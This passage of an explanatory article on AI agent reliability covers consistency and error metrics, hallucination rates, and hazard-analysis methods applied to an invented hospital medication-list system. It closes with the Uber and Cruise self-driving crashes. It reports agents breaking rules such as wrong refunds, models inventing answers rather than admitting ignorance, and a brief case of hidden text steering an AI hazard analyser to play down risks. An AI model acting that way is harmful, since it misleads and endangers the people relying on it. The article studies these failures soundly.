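Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of success on a task, so consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, because p is 1 or 0 on every task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has the same overall success rate but scores 0.

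An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 on outcome consistency. In practice, the agent with 16.7% accuracy ranked fifth of the 15 on this measure, with a score of 0.80. It still came last overall, largely because it was so overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be independent of accuracy. A consistent failure is easier to find and guard against than a random one, provided that the tests include a case where it occurs. If the hospital's model always leaves a certain eye drop off the list, a test that includes a patient who uses the drops will reveal the omission on the first attempt. If no test patient uses them, the omission will affect every patient who does, and the model will still score highly for consistency. A buyer should therefore always read the consistency score together with the accuracy.

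### Why safety stays out of the total

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, and GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show why. According to Princeton, the model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1, which gives a safety score of 0.962.

The agent's safety score is well above its scores for consistency and predictability, which are both 0.84. The agent breaks a rule about once in every 16 tasks, but if the researchers had averaged safety in as a fourth component, its overall score would have risen from 0.89 to 0.90, making it look more dependable.

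The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard limit that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores. They also acknowledge that their measure has a weakness because it relies on a language model, GPT-4o, to identify violations and rate their severity.

### Systematic and erratic errors

If stronger models make fewer mistakes, it matters what kind of mistakes are left. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached this by giving models the same question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

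error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the tendency to be wrong in the same way on every attempt, and *variance* is the scatter between attempts. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every mistake repeats and 1 if every mistake is erratic.

For a task that an agent simply passes or fails, the split is easy to work out. With squared errors, the failure rate 1 − p becomes

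1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is the systematic part and the second is the erratic part. An agent that fails a task 9 times in 10 has a failure rate of 0.90, made up of 0.81 systematic and 0.09 erratic. If a better agent fails it only 1 time in 10, the rate is 0.10, made up of 0.01 and 0.09. The erratic part has not changed, but its share of the error has gone from a tenth to nine-tenths. A rising share of erratic errors can therefore be a sign of improvement, and nobody should read it as a rising number of errors.

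Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more erratic, even though they were about as accurate.

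The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they tended to become more erratic, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. Larger models reduced their bias (systematic error) faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

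All of the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and its largest Qwen3 model is small by current standards. Newer data from Princeton allow a rough check, because the erratic part of an agent's failure rate, its average p(1 − p), is one quarter of the difference between 1 and its outcome consistency. The six most consistent agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* range in accuracy from 20% to 75%, but the erratic part works out at 7 to 9 percentage points for each of them. The least accurate failed on 80% of its attempts, with about 73 points systematic and 7 erratic. The most accurate failed on 25%, with about 16 points systematic and 9 erratic. The more capable agents had far fewer systematic failures but no fewer erratic ones. The comparison covers only six agents on one test, and having few runs per task makes the erratic part look smaller than it is, but the pattern fits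 what Hägele and colleagues found.

The two kinds of error call for different precautions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Similarly, the hospital could have its model draft every list three times and flag any disagreement for the pharmacist. That would expose many erratic mistakes, but it would miss an abbreviation that the model misreads the same way each time. Repeating the task also doesn't help when an agent's first attempt has already cancelled someone's flight.

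### Long tasks, and what 80% success means

Errors build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will finish a 50-step task correctly only about 61% of the time. So a claim about what AI agents "can do" depends heavily on the success rate the speaker has in mind.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks and fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The *80% time horizon*, which is always shorter, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 50% figure is useful for tracking progress, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent should look at the 80% figure first.

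An 80% success rate is far below what critical uses demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 50% of five-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. If its success rate follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of task length, it would reach 99% on tasks of about a minute and a half, and 99.99% only on tasks of less than half a second. Hardly any task is that short, and this absurd result shows that measurements around 50% and 80% cannot support a claim about 99.99%.

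Safety-critical industries routinely work at such levels. Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest level of an international standard for industrial safety systems, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These figures are not directly comparable with an agent's success rate, because most failed tasks harm nobody. But if an agent fails on one task in five and only 1 in 100 of those failures is dangerous, it still fails dangerously once in every 500 tasks.

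Success rates also fall when agents must succeed repeatedly. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes a test of 18 models on routine enterprise tasks, in which a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that agents need more work, but its result is in line with Princeton's.

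### Invented facts

Hallucination rates are harder to track than accuracy, partly because people define them differently. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and penalises confident wrong answers. Karo Zieminski's newsletter lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, three leading models of spring 2026.

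These hallucination rates cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. They measure how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore still give more wrong answers. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 86%, it gives about 34 wrong answers and admits ignorance about 6 times. If a second model answers only 45 correctly but has a rate of 36%, it gives about 20 wrong answers and admits ignorance about 35 times.

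The three rates compare rival models at one time, so they can't show whether hallucination is becoming rarer. They suggest that roughly comparable models can differ greatly in how often they guess. The hospital might reasonably prefer the second model for the discharge lists, because the pharmacist can look up a dose the model has left blank but may not notice one it has made up.

### Better models get harder jobs

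Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept the good objection that a perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly consistent, which suggests that developers should simply keep making their models more capable. But they answer that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and as they improve, researchers move on to harder tests.

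As AI systems improve, users give them harder tasks, supervise them less, and are more tempted to let them work alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable while a person checks the agent's work, but not once the agent works alone.

Suppose the invented hospital replaces its model, which makes a severe mistake in 1 of every 200 drafts, with one that does so in 1 of every 1,000. If nothing else changes, one-fifth as many severe mistakes will get through to patients. But after months of nearly flawless drafts, the pharmacist may read them less closely. If she catches only 90% of the mistakes instead of 98%, 1 severe mistake per 10,000 lists gets through, the same rate as before. If the hospital decides that such a good model needs no checking, 10 per 10,000 get through, which is ten times its target. The hospital might also start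 using the model in the children's ward, where the same dosing error can do more harm.

A lower error rate also does not limit how bad a single error can be. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, including the most recent. An agent that makes this mistake half as often can still refund as much as the payment system allows. Likewise, the new model can write the same tenfold overdose as the old one unless something else in the hospital restricts the doses it can enter.

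## How can failures be found before a system is used?

The hospital can guard against a tenfold overdose only if somebody thinks of it in advance. Engineers in older safety-critical industries search for such failures with a *hazard analysis*, a structured study, mostly on paper, of the ways a system could harm someone. Four common methods are HAZOP, fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA. All four trace causes and effects through the system, but they start from different points and tend to find different failures.

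### The discharge lists in detail

Hazard analysis depends on details, so the running example needs a fuller description. The hospital, its patients and all its figures are invented. Its discharge process has four steps:

1. A doctor decides that a patient can go home, and software gathers her record: the drugs she took before admission, the drugs she received on the ward, recent blood results and the doctors' notes.
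2. A language model drafts her medication list, with a dose, a frequency and a duration for each drug.
3. A pharmacist compares the draft with the record, corrects it and approves it.
4. A nurse prints the approved list and hands it to the patient, who follows it at home.

The hospital uses the system only for adults on a few named wards, and it wants at most 1 severe error per 10,000 lists to reach a patient. The main hazards are that a patient goes home with no list, or with a list that gives a wrong dose, omits a drug, or includes a drug she should not take.

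The same example patient illustrates all four methods. She normally takes 5 mg a day of warfarin, an *anticoagulant* (a drug that slows blood clotting). Too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can let a clot form and cause a stroke. In hospital she needs an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, so her doctor lowers the dose to 3 mg a day until the antibiotic course ends. A correct medication list gives 3 mg until then and 5 mg afterwards.

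### HAZOP: working through guide words

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) explores how deviations from what a system should do might contribute to a hazard. A team that knows the system takes one element at a time, agrees on what it should do, and applies a fixed set of *guide words* to it. Applying five guide words to the warfarin entry might produce the following results.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
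|---|---|---|
| None | The list leaves out warfarin | Stroke |
| More | 30 mg instead of 3 mg | Severe bleeding |
| Less | 0.3 mg instead of 3 mg | Stroke |
| Other than | A second anticoagulant appears beside the warfarin | Severe bleeding |
| Late | The list arrives after the patient has left, and she goes back to 5 mg | Bleeding |

Anyone listing possible mistakes would probably think of "more" and "less". "Other than" is more useful because the team has to imagine outputs that nobody has yet thought of as errors. Suppose the ward gave this patient injections of heparin, another anticoagulant, for her first few days. If the model copies both drugs from the record into its list, each entry is accurate, but together the drugs could cause a severe bleed. A test that compared each entry with the record would miss this error.

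### Fault trees: working down from a hazard

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. An analyst picks one hazard, puts it at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes. At an AND gate, all the events below have to occur for the event above to occur. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. A simple tree for the wrong warfarin dose looks like this:

- **The patient goes home with a wrong anticoagulant dose on her list** (AND)
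  - **The draft has a wrong dose** (OR)
    - The record has a wrong dose, and the model copies it
    - The record is right, but the model writes something else
    - The software that sends the record to the model drops a line or changes a unit
  - **The pharmacist approves the draft without correcting the dose** (OR)
    - She overlooks a difference between the draft and the record
    - She finds no difference, because the record has the same wrong dose

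A wrong dose in the record appears on both sides of the AND gate at the top, so one error can endanger the patient even though the gate seems to require two. The wrong dose misleads the model, and the pharmacist has no chance of noticing because she checks the draft against the same record. The design therefore misses what McDermid and colleagues describe as a standard aim, that no single failure should be able to cause a hazard.

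Engineers look for such weak points by listing the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the top event. Most of the sets in this tree contain two events, such as a model error and an oversight by the pharmacist, but the wrong record forms a set on its own. If 1 record in 2,000 contained a severe error of this kind, those errors alone would send 5 wrong lists home per 10,000, five times the hospital's target, even if the model were perfect.

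### FMEA: working up from a part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. A few rows of an FMEA for the hospital's model might read as follows.

| How the model fails | Effect on the list | Effect on the patient if nobody notices | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
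| It misreads an abbreviation | "Daily" instead of "weekly" | Overdose, possibly fatal for some drugs | The total weekly dose is unusually high |
| It stops at a length limit | The last drugs on a long list are missing | Untreated illness | The list has fewer drugs than the record |
| It invents a drug | An extra entry | Side effects or a dangerous interaction | Nothing in the record matches the entry |
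| It uses notes from an earlier admission | An outdated dose | Overdose or underdose | The dates don't match |

The length limit is the kind of failure that people typically find with this method. Someone working down from "wrong anticoagulant dose" might never consider it, but an engineer who knows how language models work will list it early. The limit affects the patients who take the most drugs, who are often the sickest.

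With hardware, engineers can usually add a failure rate to each row. A resistor has only a few ways to fail, such as an open circuit, and manufacturers have made millions of nearly identical resistors, so published tables can give a reasonable estimate of how often each failure occurs. No such table could work for a language model. A model can write almost any text, so the analyst has to choose the categories of failure, and the list has no natural end. Its error rate depends on the input, so a model may often misread abbreviations in one hospital and never in another that bans them. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas resistors fail mostly independently. The next version of the model may also behave differently.

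Pan and colleagues therefore recommend tying any reported failure rate to a stated version of the measurement procedure, rather than treating it as a property of the model. The hospital would have to measure its own failure rates and remeasure them after a change.

Their paper also offers an FMEA table for AI, which lists the typical causes, warning signals and controls for 12 failure modes. For example, a model can be *brittle*, meaning that small changes in the input disrupt its behavior. This may happen because the model relies on superficial cues. The warning signal is a large change in the output when someone rewords the input, and the controls include checks on the format of the data. Another row covers "zombie memory", where an agent keeps reusing old information it should have discarded.

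The table has no column for effects, although an FMEA is supposed to cover them as well as failure modes. The omission is understandable, because effects depend on where people use the model. But a hospital could use the table only as a checklist of causes and would have to work out the consequences itself. Pan and colleagues' case studies illustrate statistical models for failure data, so they do not show how well the table works on a real system.

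Their definition of failure is stricter than most because it includes correct answers that a model reaches by invalid reasoning, since the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. It is more lenient when a model notices that it lacks information and passes the case to a person, which counts as a success. A model that leaves the warfarin dose blank in a draft and asks the pharmacist to fill it in would therefore be behaving reliably.

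A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can cover the process of building a model as well as the finished product. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by the self-driving truck developer Torc, presents a version for machine learning. Torc complains that an international report on AI and safety lists FMEA "at the process level" as a method but gives little guidance on how to do it.

### STPA: looking for unsafe control

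In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a matter of control. In her view, people, machines and organisations keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Older methods treated an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors, an approach that worked less well as software made systems more complicated. Leveson and John Thomas based *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) on her view.

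The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of the control structure. A *controller* is anyone or anything that makes decisions affecting another part of the system, a *control action* is what it does to that part, and *feedback* is the information it gets back. In the hospital, the main loop runs as follows:

> doctor → record → model → draft → pharmacist → approved list → patient → blood test → doctor

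| Controller | Control action | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sets the doses in the record | Blood results, what the patient reports |
| Model | Drafts the list | The record at the time of drafting |
| Pharmacist | Corrects and approves the draft | The draft and the record |
| Patient | Takes the drugs | The list, and how she feels |

Drawing the loop already shows a gap in the feedback. Once the patient is home, her blood results go to her family doctor, so the ward staff may never learn that their list made her bleed.

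In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out: the controller does not take the action, takes it when it causes a hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For the pharmacist's approval, this might give:

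- **Not taken:** she is off sick, nobody replaces her, and the patient leaves without a list.
- **Taken, with harmful results:** she approves a draft that has 30 mg instead of 3 mg.
- **Wrong time:** she approves the list while the doctor is still waiting for a blood result.
- **Wrong length of time:** the hospital postpones the discharge by two days, but the approval stays valid.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the pharmacist could approve the list too early. At 10:00 the model drafts the list and correctly copies the warfarin dose of 3 mg. At 10:30 the pharmacist checks the draft against the record and approves it. At 11:00 a blood result shows that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly, so the doctor lowers the dose in the record to 2 mg. At noon the nurse prints the approved list, and the patient goes home with instructions to take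 3 mg.

Nothing broke in this story, and nobody made what the hospital would normally call a mistake. The model's draft was accurate, the pharmacist's check was careful and the doctor's decision was right. The problem was in the doctor's and pharmacist's *process models*, the pictures that controllers have of the system around them. The doctor believed that the list would be updated to match the record, while the pharmacist believed that the record was final. The hospital could address this by making every approval lapse when the record changes, whereas a better language model would not have helped.

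The AI's position in such a diagram may shift. On paper, the pharmacist controls the model's draft, but if managers expect her to approve 60 lists an hour and explain every change, the model in effect controls her. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, observed that a warning system for newborn babies constrained doctors' decisions where a hospital required them to use it, although it was officially only an aid. They encourage analysts to treat such control relationships as dependent on context.

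### What each method adds

A good team might find any of these problems with any of these methods, but each method makes some failures easier to see. Mylius concedes that other systematic methods could reach results similar to those of STPA.

| Method | What it found in the example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Two anticoagulants, each copied correctly | Combinations of deviations, and whether the pharmacist would catch them |
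| Fault tree | A wrong record that defeats the model and the pharmacist together | Hazards that nobody chose as a starting point |
| FMEA | Drugs missing from the end of long lists | Harm that needs several failures, or none |
| STPA | A dose that changes after approval | How probable anything is |

A team can also use the results of one method in another. After the analyst finds the late change of dose through STPA, they can add it to the fault tree as a new branch. It belongs under an OR gate at the top because it bypasses the pharmacist's check. The hospital can then search its records to see how often doctors change doses that late.

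### STPA on real AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three real systems. The first was a statistical model from the Netherlands that warns doctors of *sepsis* (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies. The second was a Canadian learning algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen.

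Many of the unsafe actions they found involved a fault, such as an insulin pump that released too little. Others came from poor design decisions, like choosing misleading clinical measurements as inputs for the sepsis model, or from bad communication, as when developers received incomplete safety requirements. The team also found a danger specific to AI, which was that retraining, updates or wider use could change what a system did faster than its safeguards changed. STPA had traditionally dealt with systems whose abilities stayed the same.

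The lead researcher checked the hazards against published work and with experts, but the study did not compare STPA with another method on the same systems. It therefore shows that STPA can be used on AI and produces plausible hazards, but not how many hazards a different method would have found or how many both would have missed. Rismani and colleagues also say that their types of loss scenario are not exhaustive.

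Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI company's internal use of an agent. He found causes of failure that the sketch did not spell out, including organisational ones, such as security staff lacking the authority to shut a system down when managers want the work finished. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so this was not a hard test of STPA.

The best evidence on how much staff time STPA takes comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google judged that fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a modest amount of staff time for a large company, but a hospital might find it hard to spare two engineers.

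### What the standards require

Carmakers have the most specific guidance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends two older car standards, one on faults and one on functional insufficiencies, to the AI parts of a vehicle. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who follow the older standards.

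This division makes sense because a pedestrian detector cannot injure anyone by itself, so engineers first have to establish what happens to the car when it misses someone. ISO/PAS 8800 then covers the narrower analysis of how the AI part could contribute to harm, with an emphasis on insufficiencies, and includes a worked example of STPA. According to Ansys, which sells engineering software, this part of the document also covers HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA. So the document mostly adapts existing methods.

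ISO already lists the 2024 edition of the guidance as due for revision. According to ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements, were at the earliest stage of the process in February 2026.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, offers guidance but sets no requirements. This is the report whose advice on FMEA Torc found insufficient. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

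A planned specification, TS 22440, would set requirements for the same three situations, according to *Artificial intelligence* by the German standards body DIN. Engineers would use it with their industry's functional safety standards. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

### Letting a language model do the analysis

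A thorough analysis involves hundreds of small, repetitive questions, which makes it tempting to give the work to a language model. Mylius sees it as an incidental benefit of STPA that its small, documented steps are easier to delegate and check than an open-ended discussion.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes using ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT's results tended to be conservative and less comprehensive. STPA-specific instructions made its answers more pertinent, while general advice on writing prompts made no significant difference. The paper concludes that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human involvement, but that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. Current models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of early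 2023 and would presumably leave out less.

It is hard to measure how many hazards a language model misses. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested a model on identifying unsafe control actions in a simple water heater, and two experienced analysts sorted its answers into useful and correct, incorrect, and not useful. This kind of grading identifies bad answers, but it doesn't detect hazards that the model never mentioned.

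*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for its tool on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. Comparison with existing analyses can show what a model left out that people had found, but not what those people missed, so a tool could match their work perfectly and still have the same gaps.

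*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied another hazard-analysis tool to itself. Two Claude models listed the hazards of using language models for this work. One was that an engineer might treat the result of a single run as settled when a second run would have given a different list. Another was that text hidden in a system's description might instruct the model to play down certain hazards. The tool might also carry over details from an earlier analysis of a different system. Combining the lists from several runs would reduce the first problem, but it would not add hazards that the model overlooks every time.

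### Too many uses to analyse?

A general-purpose model can draft medication lists, but it can also write poems, plan holidays and summarise contracts. A critic might reasonably object that nobody could finish a hazard analysis of a model with so many uses.

The critic is right about a model on its own, and the difficulty is older than AI. ISO 26262, the older car standard, allows a supplier to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle will use it. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this hard even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one at the back and two at the front, or motors for the rear wheels only. Covering every arrangement was more complicated than analysing an actual car.

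But the hospital can start from one use of the model and the hazards of that use, without analysing everything else the model can do. Rismani and colleagues did this with image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague for anyone to tell whether a hazard was controllable, so they narrowed the analysis to producing and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard. In that narrower use, people could control the spread of false or harmful images through the prompt, the filters and the decision to publish. Habli and colleagues argue more generally that the risk of a general-purpose model has to be considered as part of a wider system carrying out specific tasks.

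The drawback of this approach is that the analysis covers only the use it started from. If the hospital extends the system to the children's ward, where doses often depend on body weight, that is a new use with new hazards. Someone also has to notice when staff begin using the model in ways that nobody analysed. Parts of an old analysis may carry over to a new one, but an organisation that uses a model in 20 ways still has to keep 20 analyses up to date.

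### Is the list of hazards complete?

None of the four methods can prove that every hazard has been found. Mylius argues that people need a systematic method to be highly confident that they have missed nothing significant. The safety frameworks he reviewed from leading AI developers mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but don't describe a systematic method in detail.

A systematic method lets a reviewer see which questions the team asked. If the hospital's diagram has 10 control actions, STPA requires 40 questions, and the reviewer can check that the team answered them all. But this shows only that the analysis covers everything in the diagram. If a daughter fills the patient's pill box from an outdated list and the diagram leaves her out, none of the questions will concern her. The same applies to an element that a HAZOP team never discusses or a failure mode that never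 enters the FMEA.

One way to estimate what is missing comes from wildlife biology, where researchers count animals they can't all see. Suppose two teams analyse the discharge process separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the teams found 46 different hazards, so about 4 would still be missing. But some hazards are easier to find than others. Both teams will spot the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams with the same training may also miss the same hazards, and two runs of the same language model are even more likely to. A hospital can use the calculation to learn that its list is far from complete, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few hazards are missing.

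For this reason, the hospital has to keep updating the list after the system goes into use. If a patient is harmed in a way that isn't on the list, the hospital knows its analysis had a gap, and investigators can use the control diagram to start looking for others. STPA's companion method for such investigations, *causal analysis based on systems theory* (CAST), uses the same kind of diagram to work backwards from an accident.

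## How are failures of self-driving vehicles analysed?

Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards to its causes. Self-driving cars suit this method well because they record what their sensors detected and what their software decided. The 2018 crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg is one of the best-documented cases. Later failures in San Francisco and Wuhan raise a different question about what a car should do after something has gone wrong.

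### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before impact from the car's data.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a driving system that used cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car approached at 44 mph.

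| Seconds before impact | The software's label for her | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Will stay where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Will stay where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Will drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Will stay where it is |
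| 2.5 | Bicycle | Will ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. This happened repeatedly with the pedestrian, although a few saved positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it was classified. The software also never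 assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency. It was also foreseeable. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the road, and Uber had used motorised dummies to train them for this hazard but left it out of its software.

### Why the car did not brake

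Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. During that second the software checked the hazard again, or the operator could take over, but the car did not warn her that it was waiting. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

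A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, ignoring delays in the brakes themselves, suggests that removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength because Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

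The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reached a similar conclusion by driving the same car model towards a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course.

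### From the operator to the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again 6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

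The investigators then asked why Uber had depended so heavily on the operator's attention. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable, an effect researchers call *automation complacency*. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

Uber used to put two people in each car. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events, it moved to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the months before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to know that inattention was a problem. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

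The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture lay behind these weaknesses. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. The official wording can be criticised for still putting an individual first, since the investigators themselves considered her kind of lapse typical. But the NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the national road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities, and none dealt with how software recognises pedestrians.

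By then, Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber also worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system active, put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away for several seconds. If Uber had only fixed the software, one tired or bored operator would have been the only safeguard against the next unknown weakness.

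### San Francisco: a harmful attempt to reach safety

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and ran over her. It stopped briefly, then set off again with her trapped underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a Cruise robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi could have detected the danger well before the impact, because 4.8 seconds before hitting the pedestrian it predicted that her path and another car's would meet. But its software did not consider collisions between other road users. After the other car hit her, the software lost track of her intermittently,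 just when she was most likely to move unusually.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

What happened next depended on a *safe state*, a condition of acceptable risk that a system can fall back to. Carmakers often use the term "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the usual definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Cruise's software could try to reach this condition by pulling over, which makes sense after a light knock from another car.

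The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and severely injuring her. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car did not detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and got its own position wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify them as a person.

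In STPA, a hazard-analysis method that looks for unsafe control, pulling over was an unsafe control action because the software's model of the situation was wrong. Cruise's remote assistants might have corrected the error, but they had no time to do so. They connected to the car within 5 seconds, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should not move again without at least a remote worker's approval.

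The hazard in this crash was a car moving while a person was underneath it. Some Cruise staff called the chain of events unrealistic or an "insane hypothetical". It was unusual, but a cyclist could also fall under a car, or a child could crawl under one after a ball. An analyst who started a fault tree from the hazard would not have needed to imagine a hit-and-run in the next lane.

### Who investigates, and with what purpose

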